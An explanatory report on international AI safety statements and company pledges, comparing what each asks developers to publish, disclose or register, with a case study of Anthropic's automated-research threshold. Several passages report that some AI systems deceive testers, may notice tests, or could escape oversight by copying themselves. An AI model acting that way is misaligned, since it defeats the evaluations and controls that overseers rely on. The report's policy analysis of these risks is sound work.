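# Published safety frameworks, disclosure to governments and model registration in international AI statements

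## The statements, their signatories and the three demands

Published safety frameworks, disclosure to governments and model registration let people outside an AI company learn about the powerful systems it builds. Since 2023, groups of scientists have asked governments to require such information, and companies have promised to supply some of it. A safety framework states which severe risks a company tests for, at what level it will act, and what it will do. Disclosure means giving the public or a government information about a model, its risks or its tests. Registration means entering a model or its training in a public authority's records.

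Most of the requests and promises come from two sources. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists who issue joint statements, addressed mainly to governments. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are pledges about their own conduct that companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither the statements nor the commitments are legally binding.

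### Frontier models and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The demands concern only the most capable models, called frontier models. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that handles many kinds of task and is at least as able as the most advanced models. The bar rises as those models improve, so a model that met the definition in 2023 would fall far short in 2026. An official also cannot tell from the definition whether a model still in training will qualify.

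That is one reason to count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, perform about 9 × 10^25 in a hundred days at full speed. A developer knows the total roughly before training starts, when there is no model yet to test, and an inspector could check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. The total is informative because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, although the relationship is loose because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

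A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies to a model or its developer. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, found by testing the model, above which a duty or a company's own promise applies. A government might require a report on every model that took more than a set number of FLOP to train, or on every model that enables a person with no training in biology to grow a virus. Checking the first rule takes arithmetic, while checking the second takes a finished or half-finished model, people who know how to test it, and some agreement on what counts as help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty based on a compute threshold. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, calls for registration above compute or capability thresholds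 but gives no figures for them.

A red line is something that, according to a statement's signatories, no AI system should ever do or be able to do. The Beijing group drew five, one of which forbids systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. People also use the phrase more loosely. The Seoul companies promised to name levels of risk that they would treat as intolerable unless they had adequate precautions. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, welcomed these thresholds as red lines. A company with adequate precautions may cross a Seoul threshold, but the Beijing signatories made no such exception.

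### The scientists' dialogues

Four computer scientists began IDAIS in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, in partnership with the nonprofit FAR AI, the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories. Most are professors, but they also include the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a former head of the UK Government Office for AI and a doctoral student.

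The Safe AI Forum, which started inside FAR AI and became independent in late 2024, organises the series. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all the meetings, which took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The partners that help host them vary, and have included the Beijing Academy of AI for the second meeting, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, for the third, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative for the fifth. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part in Beijing and Venice, and former heads of state joined the later sessions in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

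*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, presents the Pugwash Conference as the model for IDAIS. It argues that Pugwash, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which supports IDAIS. Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, has made the more modest claim that many governments, including China's, use its statements as a reference when they write policy, but he gave no example.

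Signing an IDAIS statement does not commit anyone to anything. Twenty-four people signed the statement in Beijing, including Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The newsletter AI Safety in China called these two signatures notable because neither man had previously voiced much concern about the risks it describes, but added that signing did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure.

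### The companies' pledges

Two months later Zhipu did make a commitment of its own. It was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the United Kingdom and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit they hosted. Nine of the companies were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the only one from China. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of other Chinese firms a substantial limitation. In February 2025 Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined, bringing the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese (MLex, 2025).

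These are promises by firms about their own conduct, so they have more substance than an appeal by scientists. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not reduce far enough. The pledges are explicitly voluntary, carry no penalty, and let each company choose its own thresholds. Bengio welcomed them on the day but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

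### Declarations by states, and laws

Governments also signed statements in Seoul, separate from the companies' pledges. Ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, and a day later ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. In the declaration, the leaders only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, without adopting them or undertaking to enforce them. China signed neither statement, although Chinese scientists had signed the IDAIS statements and a Chinese company had signed the pledges. China and the United States both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with 84 other countries, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’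 AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

The glossary of *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines obligations as legally binding duties under international law and commitments as voluntary agreements. A national law creates a duty inside one country, enforced by a regulator or a court. A company that breaks such a law can face a fine or an order to stop, while one that breaks a Seoul pledge risks embarrassment.

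Companies have continued to make pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. In early December several of the same firms signed ten further principles in Britain, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists asked for thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone"; the English text appears after the Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

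### The three demands

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples of published safety frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of them. Each is a public plan that covers the company's models in general, including models that do not exist yet. A system card is a report that a company publishes with one particular model, giving its test results and known risks. It provides evidence about whether the company followed its framework.

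A developer might find that its new model can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. Publishing the test results would show attackers what the model can do and perhaps where to look. The developer could instead send the details to its government's cybersecurity agency and tell the public only that a risk exists. The Seoul companies promised openness to the public except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they would share the fuller account with trusted actors such as their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. The word "disclosure" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies who receives the information.

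In the simplest form of registration, a company planning a large training run tells a ministry who it is, where the computers are and how much compute it expects to use, and an official records it. The Beijing signatories wanted registers so that governments would have "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders" and the means to act against dangerous models. A register provides that visibility directly, but officials need some other law to act on what it contains.

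### Registration and its neighbours

Under a licensing rule, a company needs an authority's approval before it can proceed, while under a registration rule it can proceed once it has filed an entry. Chinese lawyers took these different approaches in two competing drafts of a national AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a list of risky AI applications that would need approval in advance. In 2024, drafters led by Zhang Linghan dropped that list and proposed that developers register "critical AI systems" with the government, including models above some unspecified scale. They also proposed a yearly safety test, which shows that one law can easily combine registration with other duties.

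A register entry might record that a model exists and how many FLOP it took to train, while a test before release can show whether the model could help someone build a weapon. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to such testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. The Trump administration also blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models until October 2026. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter, because a company cannot take back what people have already copied. Testing only before release also leaves out a company's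 use of a model in its own work, which can happen before release or without any release.

Incident reporting covers things that have already gone wrong, so a registry of incidents is different from model registration. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The IDAIS scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 listed model registration, disclosures and incident reporting side by side in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), and separately proposed that developers should have to make a convincing case for a model's safety before deploying it.

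### The disasters in view

All of these requests stem from two fears, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, for example when criminals use one to shut down a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm that AI systems do when they act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them. The ministers in Seoul raised both, citing models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates malicious use from malfunctions, a category that includes loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

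Misuse involves a customer or thief the developer may never have heard of, while in loss of control the danger comes from the system itself and may surprise the developer as much as anyone. In either case, a government that had read the company's framework, received its test results and registered the model would know a good deal about it. What could the government do with that knowledge, and when would it be useless?

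## What each statement asks developers to publish, disclose or register

The five IDAIS statements and the Seoul commitments differ in what information about AI they ask developers to hand over, when, and in how much detail. These differences affect what a government can do with the information.

### Oxford and Beijing

The Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommends "mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models" above a capability threshold, but does not specify the threshold. The statement came from a meeting of more than twenty scientists and governance experts at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023, and some of them signed it, according to Tsinghua AIR. The organisers released it on 31 October, the day before the governments' summit at Bletchley Park opened.

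The registration requirement would apply to a laboratory that trained a powerful model, a cloud company that sold access to it, and a bank that ran a copy on its own machines. It would also cover open-source copies and derivatives, which are models that other people make by altering the original. The developer of an open-weight model does not know who holds the copies, so officials would have to rely on the holders, possibly thousands of them, to come forward. The signatories also wanted governments to be able to terminate a system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. Officials would have to find the copies to shut them down, which may be why the register was to cover users as well as developers, although the signatories did not connect the two ideas.

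The Oxford signatories said developers should have to give "relevant authorities" comprehensive risk assessments, policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The policies closely resemble the safety frameworks that companies now publish, but the signatories wanted officials to receive them and did not mention the public. The predictions are a more unusual request. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will fail nine in ten hacking tasks, and the model then completes half of them in an outside test. The authority has learned that the model is dangerous and that its developer does not understand it well. The Beijing and Venice signatories did not repeat this request.

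The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits of developers' security and of their models' safety. Monitoring data centres would give officials a way to detect large unregistered training runs. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross red lines. Two of the conveners went further in the release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety before training as well as before deployment, and Russell said that those who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems", which would in effect require developers to have a licence.

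The statement IDAIS issued in Beijing in March 2024 added training runs and a compute threshold to what was to be registered. It calls on governments to immediately begin registering "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". These additions move registration to before training starts. Under a capability threshold alone, a developer might register a model only after its own staff had begun using it.

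In other respects the Beijing request is narrower. It does not mention sellers, users or open-source copies, or list documents for developers to hand over. Developers would have to show convincingly, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines, but the signatories did not specify who would judge the evidence.

The scientists were more definite about countries that might refuse to take part. An international audit would decide whether a country's regulations met global standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result. If those standards included registration, companies from a country without a register could lose that access. On the second day the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS, which organised the meeting, reported that the officials were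 enthusiastic but did not report any promise from them to set up a register.

### The Science paper and the Seoul commitments

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The paper asked regulators to require the registration of key information on frontier systems and their datasets throughout the systems' life cycle, so developers would have to update entries as a model changed. It also asked regulators for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring of supercomputer use. Until such laws were ready, it asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take specified safety measures if tests find specified dangerous abilities.

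The Seoul companies made a promise of roughly this kind the next day. In the introduction to the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments released, the companies agreed to demonstrate how they had met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. The text's eight numbered paragraphs supply the framework's contents. Each company was to explain how it had chosen its thresholds for intolerable risk, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and describe how it would reduce risks and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If a company later changed its approach, it was to tell the public and give its reasons.

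Some of the commitments require little. In the eighth paragraph the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging their models and frameworks. A company could keep that promise by stating that nobody outside takes part. The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices. One is to report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate, which system cards do. Another is "to work toward information sharing", but no recipient or date is specified.

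Under the text, governments mainly advise and test. Companies were to consider any tests by their home governments when assessing risks, and to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including those governments, as appropriate. Britain co-hosted the summit but was not the home government of any of the sixteen original companies, because none had its headquarters there. It could receive the fuller account promised to trusted actors only if a company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

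The Seoul text does not call for a registry or set a compute threshold. The companies could not have set up a public register, which only a public authority can keep, but they could have promised to notify their governments of large training runs and did not. A note at the end lists what a company may base its thresholds on, including a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. Training compute could qualify only under the last item, "other relevant risk factors".

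The companies could each choose their own thresholds, but on the summit's second day 27 governments and the EU committed to developing shared ones, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. These would mark the point at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. Ministers also agreed to develop safety tests compatible across countries.

### Venice

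By September 2024, the scientists were treating registration as part of emergency planning. The Venice statement from IDAIS proposed agreements through which national AI safety authorities would "commit to implement model registration and disclosures", along with incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. It did not define tripwires, but the word usually means conditions, agreed in advance, that trigger a response, such as a test result that obliges a developer to stop training. An international body would ensure that states adopted registration, disclosure and tripwires as a minimum.

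The Venice statement made registration an obligation between governments, whereas the Oxford and Beijing statements treated it as a matter of domestic law that every country should adopt. The Venice signatories did so because they feared emergencies that cross borders. A model that escaped control in one country could cause harm in another within hours, and registers in both countries would at least tell the authorities which developer to call. The statement did not describe such a case, but it did ask for a global contingency plan, which would need this information.

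The statement sets no threshold for registration. It also does not specify what developers would disclose or to whom, although disclosure appears in a list of duties for safety authorities, which suggests that the authorities would be the recipients. It is much more specific about a separate safety assurance scheme built around early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability indicating that a model may be near a red line. For the red line on weapons, an early warning might be a model that can correct a novice's mistakes in handling viruses. A model below such a threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

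The signatories wrote that test results alone would not be enough because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". They suggested that, for models above the early-warning thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. The Venice scheme is therefore a form of licensing for these models, with registration and disclosure as the minimum that every state should implement.

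The Venice text also raises the problem of whether a register can be trusted. The signatories wanted research into methods that would let one state check another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs", without exposing private information. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what happens during training, and mechanisms built into AI chips. If such methods worked, American and Chinese officials would have reason to believe each other's declarations. The signatories expected comprehensive verification to come only eventually.

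### Shanghai and London

The scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. In its summary of the resulting statement, IDAIS lists three calls. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, simulated attacks, and monitoring before and after deployment. Governments should agree on verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of leaving developers to add safety at the end.

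*Special Edition*, published by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, found that much of the statement echoed earlier ones but identified one important change. Earlier signatories had treated the dangers as largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at control. This matters for disclosure because developers can only report what they know, and if a model misleads its testers, their report will also mislead the officials who read it.

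Two months later, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which had a similar emphasis. It warned that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively while people were giving them more freedom to act. It called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Under such an agreement, information from developers would be useful mainly as evidence that no system had crossed a red line.

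The London meeting, in April 2026, focused on attackers outside government who might use AI. The English text published by Tsinghua AIR does not ask developers to register models or publish safety frameworks. For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before deployment, and its developer would delay release. The delay, which need not be permanent, would give officials time to assess the risk and others time to fix the systems the model could attack. The signatories considered this delay particularly important for open-weight models. A legal compact would establish these rules.

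Governments would still learn a great deal about the models under this plan, but through direct access. The signatories wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for hacking ability and for help with biological weapons. For biology, they proposed levels of oversight modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest systems "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Officials with access to a model can run tests the company never thought of, which its own report would not cover, but only if the government employs people who know how.

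The London text uses the word "disclosure" in a different sense. Its signatories asked for mechanisms for "vulnerability disclosure", which means telling a software maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it before criminals use it. They also wanted governments and industry to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. Both measures cover information about software and attackers, and neither would require a developer to reveal anything about its model.

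### The demands side by side

In the table below, "nothing" means the text contains no such demand. The Shanghai row is based on the organisers' summary, which is much shorter than the statement.

| Statement | Publish | Disclose to government | Register | Trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Nothing | Risk assessments, risk policies, predictions of behaviour | Creation, sale or use of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | Capability threshold, level not given | Governments, through domestic regulation |
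| Beijing, March 2024 | Nothing | No documents listed; evidence that systems will not cross red lines | Models and training runs | Compute or capability thresholds, no figures | Governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety framework; models' capabilities and limits | Details unsuitable for the public, as appropriate | Nothing | Applies to frontier models; each company sets its risk thresholds | The companies that signed |
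| Venice, September 2024 | Nothing | "Disclosures", contents not given; safety cases | Models | None given for registration; early-warning thresholds for safety cases | National safety authorities, with an international body |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not covered in the summary | Not covered in the summary | Not covered in the summary | Evaluations apply to advanced models | Developers; an international body for red lines |
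| London, April 2026 | No safety framework | Early access to models with high biological risk | Nothing | Cyber capability thresholds, set jointly | Governments and developers, the United States and China above all |

The scientists mainly ask developers to give information to governments, while the companies promise to publish information. A company could therefore keep every Seoul promise without any government knowing that it had begun a large training run. The scientists who asked for registers did not ask for public access to them, so a government could carry out the whole Oxford programme without the public learning anything. Describing both kinds of text as calls for "transparency" hides this difference, though they complement each other.

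None of the texts gives a number for any threshold. Two governments could therefore both claim to have done what the Beijing signatories asked, even if one set its compute threshold low enough to register every large training run in the country and the other set it too high to register any. The signatories wanted "globally aligned requirements", which would rule this out in principle, but they left governments to negotiate the figure.

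The texts also differ on models that companies keep in-house. The Oxford demand covers the creation and use of a model, so a developer would have to register a powerful system even if only its own researchers used it. The Beijing demand would also cover such a system, because it applies to training runs. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before and during training "as appropriate", but each company decides when that is appropriate. In the London plan, crossing a threshold leads to testing before deployment and a delayed release. It is unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. If it does not, a company could use a dangerous model in its own work without triggering either duty.

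### The Seoul pledge at later summits

The Seoul text sets one deadline, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and took note of their voluntary commitments, but did not make the companies' pledge binding.

The Seoul pledge did not require anyone to revisit it after the Paris summit. It names no body to collect the frameworks or compare them with its eight paragraphs, and it sets no date for a review, so outside readers had to judge whether a framework met the commitments. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contained no concrete commitments and provided neither a body nor a review date.

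Companies in China signed a separate set of safety commitments. A government-backed association released an updated version at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and five companies joined the seventeen that had signed the original. Concordia AI reported that the commitments cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and model transparency, and that the accompanying website summarised 43 common practices for meeting them. Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail about what individual companies do. The new text also mentions risks "in frontier fields" without defining them. A foreign government would learn less from these commitments and disclosures than from a Seoul framework that included the promised thresholds and examples.

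### Why the demands changed after 2024

No signatory has explained why the London text omits registration, which the scientists requested in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Any explanation is an inference from the documents and their timing. The London signatories may still favour registers, since they described their proposals as "necessary but not sufficient" and as illustrative steps.

The statements probably ask for different things largely because they address different dangers. The Oxford and Beijing signatories considered the dangers of advanced AI in general, and registration suits a government that does not yet know what to worry about. The London signatories focused on cyberattacks, predicting that people with minimal capacity would gain some state-level abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. A register would give a hospital's defenders little they could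 use in that time, whereas early access to the model would let them find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit.

The scientists may also have lost confidence in promises. In Venice they called the summits' results "promising initial steps" and hoped to build on companies' voluntary policies. In London they asked for law, saying that voluntary commitments would not be enough by themselves, though they did not accuse any company of breaking its word. In August 2026, Dong argued more directly against relying on good faith in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, contrasting goodwill "that remains unproven" with mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly. Dong wanted scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out what evidence developers should provide before deployment, and how outsiders could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. The commentary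 appeared four months after the London meeting and does not represent the views of the London signatories. A loss of confidence in promises would also explain the missing request for published frameworks better than the missing register, because the Oxford and Beijing signatories had always wanted registration to be compulsory.

New laws may also explain why the London signatories did not ask for registers again. By April 2026 the European Union and California had both begun to require some information from developers of powerful models, so part of the earlier request was already law. But neither law would cover a Chinese company that served only Chinese customers, and the signatories singled out China and the United States as having a particular responsibility. Those two countries had no common system, which would have been a reason to ask again if the signatories had still considered registers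 urgent.

The evidence of deception discussed in Shanghai could have led the scientists to rely less on developers' own reports and more on independent tests. The London proposals fit that explanation, but the reasons given in the text do not. They concern criminals and terrorists, and mention loss of control only as one of the future risks. The simplest explanation is still the subject of the meeting. If the scientists return to AI risk in general at the next dialogue and still don't ask for registration, the change will look deliberate.

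## What a published safety framework contains and commits a company to

Companies' published safety frameworks go by various names but have broadly similar contents. A framework covers certain risks, sets thresholds for them, describes the tests and safeguards, and identifies who will decide what to do, including whether to stop.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared those of twelve Seoul signatories for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The usual subjects are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four, and the other frameworks contain no promises about the risks they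 leave out. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that research on these dangers is still immature.

For each risk, a company usually sets one or more capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is making an advance as large as that from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Outsiders could at least argue about whether OpenAI had reached it, because it refers to models they know. Many other thresholds refer only to "meaningful uplift", or help that makes an attack easier, without any measure of how much help is meaningful.

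Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold. Their timing matters because a model can gain abilities after its first test, for example through further training or better tools. Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold, and Microsoft promised them at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies did not commit to a regular schedule.

Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards. Security measures protect against theft of a model's weights and against the model copying itself out of the company's computers. Deployment measures, such as filters on questions and answers, make misuse harder. To guard against loss of control, companies need evidence that the model will not cause harm of its own accord, and most offer research plans for this. They are more precise about security, where they can use established computer security practices. Amazon, for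 instance, names the encryption standards it uses.

A company's executives usually make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. G42 gives the task to a committee that includes its general counsel and head of technology risk.

A company may have to stop developing or running a model if its safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest thresholds, but did not promise to withdraw a model already in use. Meta promised to stop development if its measures failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". These provisions come from versions the companies published by 2025.

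### If-then commitments

The Science paper of May 2024 asked companies to make if-then commitments, which link a threshold to the safeguards it triggers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after working on it with METR. Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, later set out the general form of if-then commitments and argued that people could use them to prepare for catastrophes without first agreeing on whether the danger was near. Someone who doubts that any model will ever help a novice make a virus gives up little by promising safeguards for a model that does.

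A commitment needs to state precisely both the capability that triggers it and the safeguard it requires. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, its filters will stop 99% of attempts to get around them. Testers could check the model's ability and then the filters. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a figure like this for the safeguards on its products.

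It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a framework's threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

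### One threshold, from trigger to decision

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its own framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Such research could speed up the arrival of every other danger the policy covers. The case shows how an if-then commitment works in practice.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).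 It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

Anthropic publishes this definition and a list of changes to it. Version 3.4 narrowed the definition, so Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define.

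Anthropic reported in August that it had seen signs of acceleration by a factor of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold. Estimates this rough cannot reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public report could not make this calculation themselves.

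METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR could still publish its conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

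On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for the sale of its shares that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Outsiders cannot check the forecast because the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

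**Safeguards.** At this threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that is better at finding ways round its filters than the outsiders it pays to try. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported meeting the last of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with outside contests it ran between April and September on its filters for biological weapons. The public can see the goal, the deadline and the claim of success, but Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and only people inside the company can check whether the logs are complete.

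The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough that even teams backed by leading states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining why it believes continuing is justified. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents part of the reasoning as numbered claims so that critics can challenge a particular step. One claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive harmful tendencies that its tests missed. The company lists as one limitation that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

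The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The November determination did not identify any such model, so it is unclear whether this duty has begun. Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of the company. METR had worked under tighter terms for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though the company did neither.

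The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report afterwards. Their approval is required only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Outsiders can look for that argument in the published report but cannot read the staff's objections.

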